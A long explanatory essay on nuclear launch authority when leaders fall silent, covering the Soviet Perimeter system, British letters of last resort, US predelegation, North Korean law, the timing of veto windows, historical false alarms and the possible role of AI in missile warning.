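In February 2020 a different six-hour interval led some readers to think the United States had a dead hand. Air Force Magazine reported that missile crews must send their missiles "what is essentially a 'stand-down' order" every six hours. If a crew was ten minutes late, the missiles would operate as if the crew were dead and start monitoring for a launch command from an aircraft.

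The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that when a crew misses the prompt, a second route opens by which a human command can reach the missile. No countdown starts, and the missile does not launch without a valid command. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian whom the article quotes, added that any other launch centre can answer the prompt in place of the crew that missed it. The phrase "stand-down order" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the missiles would launch unless someone stopped them.

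*Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes the same arrangement from the aircraft's side. The airborne crew can control a missile only if the crews on the ground permit it, or if the silo allows it by default after losing contact with the launch centres. The link worked in April 2017, when the control system aboard a Navy E-6 aircraft commanded the test launch of an unarmed Minuteman. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) includes a photograph of an officer aboard the aircraft during the test.

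The prompt is a case of transfer on silence inside a default-to-hold system. The aircraft gains the ability to send the launch command, but the authority to order a launch stays with the president, and the airborne crew needs an order just as the underground crew did. A false alarm therefore does little harm. If every officer in a launch centre fell asleep, or a fault like the one in Wyoming lasted longer than the ten minutes, the missiles would accept commands from an aircraft, but its crew would have no order to launch.

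### Retaliation that may never come

A system that waits for a command needs someone with the authority to give it, a communications link that still works, and a crew or aircraft to carry it out. The United States has spent heavily on the links and on the crews and aircraft. From 1971 the launch centres had low-frequency radio receivers that nuclear explosions would disturb relatively little. Until the early 1990s Strategic Air Command (SAC) also had rockets that could fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order to the crews below.

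These back-ups have gaps. Hopkins pointed out in 2020 that no airborne command posts were flying to respond to a missile that had lost its crew. After a surprise attack, the missile might be ready to accept a command from an aircraft that was still on the ground or had been destroyed. An airborne crew also receives no status reports from the silos to show which missiles are ready to launch.

Radios, rockets and aircraft can transmit a launch order, but someone with authority must first give it. If an attack kills the president and everyone who could lawfully take over, and nobody has received authority in advance, 50 intact missiles with healthy crews will stay in their silos. American submarines are harder to find and carry the core of the country's retaliatory force, but their crews also wait for an order.

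If an attack kills a country's leaders before they order a launch, the country cannot retaliate unless a successor reaches a working transmitter. Leaders who know this have a reason to launch on warning, while they are still alive to give the order.

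## Systems in which silence transfers or releases the launch decision

Instead of launching on warning, a leader who fears dying before giving the order can arrange beforehand for somebody else to give it, or for a machine to act without an order. The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, Perimeter, and the people who worked on it disagree about whether a person or a machine took the last step. Britain and the United States have relied on written instructions to officers, and North Korea has put its arrangements into law.

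### Perimeter, step by step

According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, Soviet leaders from Brezhnev's time onward feared that American missiles could wipe them out within minutes. In the late 1960s a government commission had recommended that the country plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Launch on warning looked risky because Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would detect incoming missiles too late to give leaders much time, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). But retaliating after an attack requires an order that can still get through when the headquarters and its cables are gone. Engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, and it entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws heavily on Hoffman's book.

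In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that would carry the order. Podvig thinks the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would all have had to join the call that led to it. The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so leaders could give it on a warning they did not fully trust. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.

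*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions for this kind of retaliation. The equipment had to confirm that it had lost contact with the supreme commander, detectors had to record nuclear explosions on national territory, and the supreme commander had to have authorised the retaliation in advance, probably together with the preliminary command.

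The requirement for explosions seems to have applied to Soviet retaliation in general. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, wrote that the order for a strike under attack could be sent only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's research website, published Khromov's notes. Under this rule, the leaders' silence matters only after weapons have landed, when it is better evidence of an attack.

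Accounts differ on what counted as silence. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that after detecting a nuclear hit, the system would try to reach the defence ministry and shut itself off if it got through. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a check of the link to the General Staff, then a wait of about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to halt. The difference matters if a minister is alive and has a working telephone but cannot decide what to do. On Thompson's account, the working line would be enough to shut the system off. If the system needs an order to halt, the minister's indecision counts as silence.

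If all the conditions held, authority passed to duty officers in a deep, spherical bunker. There were three officers, according to Hoffman's account as Beudot relays it. They could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would broadcast the launch order and its codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could then launch without help from their own crews. Beudot puts the Soviet force in 1985 at 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers, with more than 6,000 warheads.

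On this account, the leaders' silence only transfers the launch decision to the three officers. If they are also silent, because they are dead, unconscious or unwilling, the command rockets stay in their silos. Perimeter is therefore a transfer system that ends in a default to hold, and Thompson's claim that it restrained Soviet leaders from launching on a false alarm doesn't require automatic firing.

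Perimeter would also have launched nothing if a surprise attack had killed the leaders before they gave the preliminary command. Soviet satellites could detect an American missile launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radars could confirm it about 14 minutes before, according to Varfolomei Korobushin, a general formerly responsible for the missile forces' control systems. The leaders had to switch Perimeter on within that time unless they had already done so because of a crisis.

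It is less clear how much of a safeguard the officers' consent would have been. Valery Yarynich, who helped design the system, called them a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse even during a real attack, since firing would achieve little if half the globe had already been destroyed. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would push the button once it had completed its short checklist. Podvig writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers had. If their orders were to fire whenever the conditions held, they resembled Minuteman crews. In that case, the officers could still have stopped a launch by doing nothing, but nobody had asked them to judge whether it was justified.

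### Was the last step ever automatic?

Part of the dispute comes from the word "automatic". Most accounts agree that the command rockets could launch missiles from their silos without local crews. They disagree about whether a person or a machine fires the command rockets.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, described an almost entirely automatic system in his New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. His main example was an exercise on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the unlock codes, from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order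 to an SS-18 missile, which launched from its silo towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart.

The exercise is good evidence that the relay worked. It provides little evidence of how the radio station would have come to send the order in a war, because the General Staff was alive and running the test. Blair also wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", but did not explain what they were. If one of those procedures fired the rocket, even the system Blair described would stop when its operators did nothing.

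Blair repeated the claim in the Washington Post in 2003, writing that the system could launch nearly the whole Russian missile force without human intervention. Podvig disputed this in the comments under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He thought Blair had mixed up different aspects of the problem. Missiles could leave their silos without their division or regimental crews, he said, but this had little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. He wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

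Perimeter's designers considered a full default-to-launch design, with a veto window and no later human decision. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan let leaders activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If the command station then received no order to stop within a set time, it would fire the command rockets by itself. The planners rejected this design because even a leader who knew the alarm was false might fail to get the stop order through. According to the chapter, there is every indication that nobody ever deployed it.

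The most direct testimony comes from interviews with former Soviet officials, whose accounts contradict one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected the interviews for the Pentagon, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published them in September 2009.

Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 1992 that the system was in place. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it. The command rockets would then send out the codes without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis. He mentioned no test of whether the leaders were still alive.

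Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, gave some support to this. According to Rijmenants's (2010) summary of his account, the "Dead Hand" was one of two triggers for the command missiles. But Kataev and Korobushin are not fully independent witnesses, because Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview, which took place in Kataev's office. Hines and colleagues explain that they tried to question people separately so that witnesses would not influence one another, but did not always manage it.

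General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote doctrine for the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues four days after Korobushin's interview that the Soviets had considered automatic retaliation and rejected it. "Automation is automation", he said, and it could cause an accidental nuclear war. His account is also somewhat ambiguous. Earlier in the same conversation, he described command missiles that launched after seismic sensors detected a massive hit. The interviewer pointed out that somebody had to push a button in the equivalent American system, and Danilevich answered "Yes that's right", which could refer to either country's rockets.

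Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave the most detailed account. He told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on the advice of a trusted general, whom Surikov identified as Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized".

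According to the automatic trigger's designer, therefore, Korobushin, one of the two main witnesses for it, had argued against building it. Korobushin may have been describing the design as if it were the finished system. He may also have wanted an American interviewer to believe the trigger existed. Danilevich said that the leadership publicly threatened a full nuclear response to even a single American weapon, but would actually have met to discuss what to do.

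A document from the time supports Surikov. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal paper that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis and notify the adversary. Belyakov would hardly have complained about neglect if such a system had just entered service. His paper does not rule out a later change, but Podvig reads the Soviet documents as showing that the idea never won enough support and that the forces never operated in that mode.

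On balance, the evidence suggests that a human had to take the last step before launch. The trigger's designer, a 1985 paper and a general who wrote doctrine all support this view, while the case for full automation rests mostly on Korobushin, Kataev and Blair's unnamed sources. Some careful writers still disagree. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several interviewees believed the Soviets had deployed the automatic trigger for use in a crisis, and that the historian Steven Zaloga reached the same view as Blair.

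Much less is known about the system today, and it is unclear whether the bunker crew can refuse to launch. Thompson's sources told him in 2009 that Perimeter still existed but no longer played the central role it had in Soviet strategy. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that it was on duty. Russia's nuclear doctrine of 2020, amended in 2024, allows nuclear use if there is reliable data that missiles are on their way, which would mean giving the order before any explosion. Podvig thinks the doctrine may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. He also thinks the basic procedures have probably not changed, because Russia's geography still gives its leaders very little warning.

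### The British letters of last resort

Britain deals with the same problem through handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British state. Each submarine carries a copy in a safe. When the prime minister leaves office, the navy destroys the letters unopened, so the public has never learned what any prime minister ordered.

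A submarine commander opens the letter only after a long loss of contact. The prime minister also names deputies to take the decision if the prime minister is dead but the government still works, so the letter applies only if they are silent too. The navy has not published its full list of checks, but the historian Peter Hennessy reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A broadcasting fault might take Radio 4 off the air for an hour, but it would not also silence the navy's transmitters for days. The crew of a hidden submarine has time to keep listening, while officers in a bunker do not if missiles are about to hit the remaining silos.

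Who decides next depends on the prime minister's letter. Public accounts describe four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. If the letter tells the commander to use their own judgement, the silence from London transfers the whole decision to them. If it orders retaliation, the prime minister, who is probably dead by then, made the decision in advance, perhaps years earlier and without knowing who would attack or why. The commander then has an order to carry out, much as a Minuteman crew does.

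Whatever the letter says, the missiles are not launched if the commander cannot open the safe or the crew refuses to act. British submarines do not need a code from shore to fire, so the crew can carry out the letter even after every headquarters has been destroyed. For the same reason, only the crew's procedures and discipline prevent a launch without an order. The letter therefore lets Britain retaliate after losing its leadership without relying on a device that detects an attack, but a few officers on the submarine must judge whether the state has ceased to exist.

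### American commanders with authority in advance

The United States gave some commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without asking the president first. This practice, called predelegation, began under President Eisenhower, who approved it in principle in 1957. By the end of 1959, a few senior commanders had received written instructions, which the government later declassified. These commanders could act if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor.

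The instructions depended on whether a decision could arrive in time, so a president who was alive and well but on the telephone to someone other than the commander could still count as silent. The commander had to judge both how urgent the attack was and whether the president was out of reach.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, though Johnson narrowed it. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, under the plan then in force, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and nobody could find the president. This applied even if the attack was small, accidental or conventional. Johnson approved a change that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

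Blair wrote in 1993 that variants of predelegation had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect. He said they applied when commanders had lost communications with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are nearly the same. Blair saw predelegation as America's own doomsday machine, which relied less on equipment than on spreading the power to launch among commanders. He added that the military held all the codes it needed to order an all-out attack, so commanders could have acted on this authority. Whether any commander has the authority today is secret.

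The American arrangement resembles the bunker version of Perimeter more than a machine that fires by itself. In both, a person takes over when the leader falls silent, and nothing launches if that person also does nothing. In Perimeter, sensors established whether the conditions were met and the officers acted on the result, whereas an American commander had to decide personally whether the flashes were nuclear and communications were cut. This left more room for good judgement, but a commander who wanted to act could also be too quick to believe that Washington had been destroyed.

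### North Korea's law and its constitution

North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, provides for an automatic strike if Kim Jong Un comes under attack. The country's revised constitution, whose text the South Korean government released in May 2026, also covers an attack on Kim, but its article on nuclear command deals with delegation. Many news reports confused the two and wrongly said that the new constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim dies.

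Under North Korea's nuclear law, if an attack by hostile forces places the leader's command and control "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). The law also gives Kim sole authority over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The clause's condition is a hostile attack that endangers command and control, and it does not mention silence. The condition would hold if a bombing raid put Kim's command and control in danger while he was alive, unhurt and giving orders. It would not hold if he died of a heart attack in peacetime, even though the silence would be complete. The wording also allows a strike earlier than Perimeter's conditions did, since it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor the loss of a communications link.

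The clause also does not specify who or what carries out the strike. "Automatically" could describe either a machine that fires when its sensors detect an attack or officers who carry out a standing plan without waiting for a further order. Under a standing plan, nothing launches if the officers are dead or refuse to act. Standing orders fit better with Kim's sole authority, because he would have approved the plan himself, and they require much less equipment. But the published wording is compatible with both readings, and an enemy planning an attack could not safely assume either.

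Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution permits the delegation of nuclear authority, but it contains no trigger or time limit and makes nothing automatic. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) compares it with the 2023 text, which gave the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, command of all the armed forces without singling out nuclear weapons. The new text gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization".

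In the Institute for the Study of War's translation of the article, the chairman "may" delegate, but the institute's discussion paraphrases this as "should", which would make delegation close to a duty. *The Leader Gets a Strong Constitution* (2026), published by 38 North, a research group that specialises in North Korea, also has "may". On that reading, authority passes only if Kim chooses to delegate it. If he has never delegated, the article gives nobody authority when he falls silent, and any launch would have to rest on the 2022 law or on secret orders. If he has already delegated, the nuclear command organisation may be able to act even while he is still alive, depending on the terms he set.

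The two groups also disagree about how new this delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War calls the article the first North Korean mention of delegating nuclear command. It links the change to South Korean plans for precision strikes on the leadership, and to mobile missiles that could lose contact with headquarters in a war. 38 North thinks practice has very probably not changed. In its view, the article only publishes, in broad terms, plans for devolved authority that have most likely existed for years and that North Korea had already written into the 2022 law. The two views are closer than they look. The clause of the 2022 law that Davenport quotes does not mention delegation, but a strike after Kim's command has collapsed requires a person or machine with the power to carry it out. If North Korea has no automatic launcher, officers must have held some form of advance authority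 since at least 2022, and the constitution has only made that authority more visible.

The Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear whether Kim would delegate such power in practice. He has spent years making sure that nobody else in the country can act without him, and a general with advance authority over nuclear weapons would be an exception.

### The systems compared

The table includes the American systems that wait for a command, because silence has a different effect at some stage in some of them. "Stops", "transfers" and "releases" describe only the effect of the first silence. The last column shows what happens if whoever comes next is also silent.

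| System | What counts as silence | Effect | Who or what acts next | If they are silent too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers under the 1958 procedure | No coded order to continue reaches the crew | Stops | Nobody; the bomber turns back | Does not arise |
| Minuteman, normal launch order | No valid order reaches the crews | Stops | Nobody | Does not arise |
| Minuteman, missed six-hour prompt | No launch centre answers | Transfers | An airborne crew, which still needs an order | Nothing launches |
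| Minuteman, lone vote (1961 design) | The other crews neither vote nor inhibit for six hours | Releases | The timer | No further human stage |
| Perimeter, usual account | Leaders have activated it, explosions occur and contact is lost | Transfers | Duty officers in a bunker | Nothing launches |
| Perimeter, original plan (rejected) | Leaders have activated it and send no stop order in time | Releases | The command rockets | No further human stage |
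| Perimeter, Blair's 1993 account | The General Staff has activated it, explosions occur and contact is lost | Releases | Automatic equipment, with a small team for mechanical tasks | Unclear |
| British letters of last resort | Long loss of contact with the British state | Transfers | The submarine commander, following the letter | Nothing launches |
| American predelegation | No presidential decision can arrive in time | Transfers | A senior commander | Nothing launches |
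| North Korea's 2022 law, read as standing orders | None needed; an attack endangers Kim's command | Transfers | Officers with a plan decided in advance | Nothing launches |
| North Korea's 2022 law, read as a machine | None needed; an attack endangers Kim's command | Releases | Automatic equipment | No further human stage |
| North Korea's 2026 constitution, Kim has delegated | Not defined | Transfers, unless the authority has already passed | The state nuclear command organisation | Nothing launches |
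| North Korea's 2026 constitution, Kim has not delegated | Not defined | Stops, as far as this text goes | Nobody | Does not arise |

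## How long a veto window lasts and how long checking takes

A leader who wants to launch missiles before enemy warheads destroy them has to finish within the warheads' flight time. Other steps use up most of that time, and the veto window is what remains:

veto window = flight time − time to detect, assess and report the attack − time to send the order and launch

The published figures come from the American default-to-hold system, so they measure the time available to approve a launch. A default-to-launch system with the same sensors and missiles would give its operator about as long to veto one, because the reports would arrive no sooner and the missiles would have to leave just as early.

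### A missile from Russia

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Bruce Blair said the president would have at most ten of those minutes to decide, according to The Japan Times (2017). Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), which draws heavily on Blair's books, puts NORAD's briefing about 20 minutes before impact and allows another five to ten minutes for sending the order and igniting the missiles.

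The sensors report on a schedule of their own. According to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, infrared satellites should detect the burning rocket motors shortly after launch, and the northern radars pick up the missiles later. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the radars' warning at about 15 minutes before impact. Together these figures give a rough timetable:

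| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missiles lift off, and satellites detect them soon afterwards |
| 0–10 | Analysts check the data, duty officers confer, and someone reaches the president |
| 10 | The briefing begins and the window opens |
| About 15 | Radars detect the missiles |
| 20 | The window closes, if launching takes ten minutes |
| 20–30 | The order goes out and the crews launch |
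| 30 | The first warheads land |

Other estimates of the president's decision time range from two to 12 minutes. Andrew Brown, in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, which allowed "at most twelve minutes". Assuming a faster launch gives a similar figure. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes and ten for warning from a 30-minute flight leaves 13. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, because confirming the attack takes up so much of the flight.

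Waiting for the radars may explain part of this gap. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for Congress, reports that American procedure requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as a satellite and a radar, before officers treat an attack as a viable threat. If officers brief the president on satellite data alone, the president has about ten minutes. If they wait for the radars, five minutes remain, including the briefing.

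The deadline depends on a decision to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Submarines at sea can survive the attack and bombers can take off, so Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can let the deadline pass and keep deliberating. A critic inside the Carter administration, also quoted by the National Security Archive, accepted that the president could decide in a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A president who runs out of time under default-to-hold loses some missiles, whereas the same delay under default-to-launch starts a nuclear war if the alarm is false.

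### A missile from offshore

A submarine can fire from much closer. Hart and Goldwater's public report gives no flight time for this case, so assume it is 12 minutes. If warning takes ten minutes and launching takes seven, the deadline for starting a launch would pass five minutes before the warning reached the leader. A default-to-launch system would fire before the leader had heard of the attack, and a default-to-hold system would lose whatever the first missiles hit. If officers could detect, assess and report the attack in three minutes, the leader would have two minutes to decide.

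On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

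The duty officer dismissed the alarm without knowing what had caused it. Two days later, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) still did not identify the cause, and described a falling Soviet space object as looking less probable. Hart and Goldwater later gave nearly that explanation, attributing the alarm to a rocket body that was close to falling out of orbit.

American commanders disagreed about how likely a real attack from close range was. According to a *Weekly Report* from the Carter years, the head of Strategic Air Command thought Soviet submarines near the coast posed a danger of surprise attack. Admiral Train, who commanded the Atlantic forces, thought it would be more alarming if the two or three submarines usually off the East Coast disappeared.

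### Four alarms that turned out to be false

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers had passed into the live display, in a way that nobody could later reproduce. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, explained how officers recognised the error. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites were also working and showed no launches.

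Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. According to Harold Brown, a conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident of this. Fighters had already taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

A faulty chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Harold Brown to Carter, the command took less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screen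 began showing missiles only after 12 minutes, and NORAD's screen never showed any.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The formal conference still ended 32 minutes after the first display, longer than a missile takes to arrive. The duty officer had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, so its length is a poor measure of how long anyone was in doubt.

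On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the bunker that monitored the satellites, judged the warning false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the sensors. According to the history blog Commonplace Facts (2015), he had to report before he could get confirmation, and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. This was a sensible judgment of probability, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small, real attack on the leadership. Ground radars could provide independent evidence only later in the supposed missiles' flight. The story relies largely on Petrov's own recollections, and there is no agreed figure for how many minutes he took.

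In January 1995 American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway to study the aurora. Russia reportedly mistook it for a missile, and the nuclear command suitcase reached President Yeltsin, according to Andrew Brown. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. According to Commonplace Facts, the Russians used eight of the ten minutes available, but that figure needs a better source.

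All four alarms occurred in systems that required a human order to launch. The next table shows what would have happened under each default if the operator had stayed silent. It assumes that a default-to-launch system fires ten minutes after the first display unless its operator vetoes the launch. An operator who is still undecided at the deadline counts as silent.

| Alarm | Minutes to clear it | Silence under default-to-hold | Silence under default-to-launch |
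|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, test data | Under 6, or 8 | No launch | Mistaken launch |
| 1980, chip | Doubted "within minutes", closed after 32 | No launch | Mistaken launch if the system reads Strategic Air Command's display, none if it reads NORAD's |
| 1983, satellites | No agreed figure | The alarm stops at Petrov's bunker | The alarm goes to the leaders as genuine, and missiles launch if they are silent too |
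| 1995, rocket | No reliable figure | No launch | Mistaken launch, unless tracking cancels the alarm first |

If clearing an alarm requires an official finding with a documented time, officers cleared none of the four alarms within five minutes and only the 1979 alarm within ten or fifteen. If an alarm counts as cleared once officers stopped believing it, they cleared the 1979 alarm within five minutes, and probably the 1980 alarm too. Under this second definition, it cannot be determined whether the other two were cleared within any of the limits.

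Some less serious American alarms ended faster. In March 1980 a conference began after a real Soviet test launch whose possible flight path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), it ended five minutes later, when officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. A false display on 28 May 1980 lasted six seconds. When the faulty chip failed again on 6 June, a conference met within two minutes and NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the data.

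### What surviving four alarms proves

Chambers and colleagues say that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it rose to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons, and that the chance of a massive American launch against no threat is extremely low. Scott Sagan, quoted by Ford, has called the difficulty with such evidence "the catch 22 of close calls". A false alarm that ends safely may show that the safeguards work, or that luck has held so far.

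Four cases are too few to decide between these readings. Even if each alarm had had a 50% chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been about a one in 16 chance that none of the four did. The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to add it to the list.

A larger count provides a little more evidence. Hart and Goldwater record 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, none of which ended in a launch. If each conference had carried a 1% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 23% chance of getting through all 147 without one. Most of those alarms were also much less convincing than the one in November 1979.

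The American cases show that officers with working sensors can quickly reject a false attack warning when the error lies in a computer between the sensors and the screen. They are weaker evidence about a crisis or a war, when an enemy may already have damaged some of the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* calls it fortunate that tensions were low in November 1979, although relations had worsened during the previous year. Nobody in these cases also had to send a valid veto before a countdown ended, which takes more than recognising an error.

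Rejecting a warning quickly can also be dangerous. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the June 1980 data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were looking for the fault. Under default-to-launch, an officer who had already sent a veto for the false alarm might have to withdraw it if a real attack followed.

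### Nominal and usable minutes

A ten-minute veto window gives an operator less than ten minutes to think. Someone first has to reach the right person, who may be asleep. That person then has to understand the report and prove their identity before the system will accept an answer. A veto needs as much protection as a launch order, because an enemy who could forge a veto could prevent the retaliation.

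An American president's emergency conference would include the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They would describe the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options. Chambers and colleagues found that most people likely to take part had little exposure to the process, and that its language and procedures could confuse unprepared participants. If joining the call takes one minute, the briefing three, authentication one and sending the veto one, a ten-minute window leaves four minutes to decide.

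A story in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director, shows how notification uses up the time a president has to decide. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and waited for a second call to confirm the attack. That call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

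Gates placed the story in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and Strategic Air Command's screen later showed 2,020 missiles.

### When extra minutes help

Extra time helps mainly if independent evidence arrives during it. As in the earlier worked example, suppose one alarm in 100 is real. A second sensor reports missiles in 95% of real attacks and in 1% of false alarms. If it also reports missiles, the probability of attack rises from 1% to about 49%. If it is working and reports nothing, the probability falls to about 0.05%. An officer who spends the same minutes rechecking the first screen learns almost nothing more about whether the attack is real, although the time may help the officer understand the report.

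In the timetable for a missile from Russia, satellite data arrives in the first minutes and radar data at about minute 15. Extending a veto window from minute 12 to minute 14 therefore adds only time to think, while extending it to minute 16 adds radar data that may show whether the attack is real. The most conclusive evidence is whether anything lands. In October 1979 the duty officer could wait until the predicted impact time had passed because no countdown forced him to act sooner. For a 30-minute flight, that evidence arrives ten minutes after the window has closed, so only a force that can retaliate after an attack can wait for it.

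The second sensor also has to be independent in practice. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command received submarine-missile data both directly from the sensors and through NORAD's computers, and only the data from NORAD were false. Before the incident, the duty officer could alert the bomber crews on any sign of an attack. Afterwards, the command told duty officers that under most conditions they should compare the two feeds first. If both feeds had passed through the faulty chip, comparing them could have falsely confirmed the attack.

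### Whether AI gives leaders more time

The case for using AI in warning systems is that it could speed up some of the checking. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data that human analysts might struggle to process in time. It could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks.

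Some of these uses of AI could have helped with past failures. A program that recognised impossible data might have caught the 1980 fault in seconds, although NORAD dealt with that fault using ordinary software that checked its outgoing messages. AI might also have flagged the reflected sunlight of 1983 as unlike a rocket's exhaust, if its training data had included similar reflections. But AI cannot make evidence arrive sooner. For example, a ground-based radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon.

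Agahi also doubts that more information always produces better decisions. Detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack. Citing a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Agahi warns that AI assessments could influence leaders without accounting for important uncertainties. A leader who receives a confident answer early may also see less reason to use the remaining minutes.

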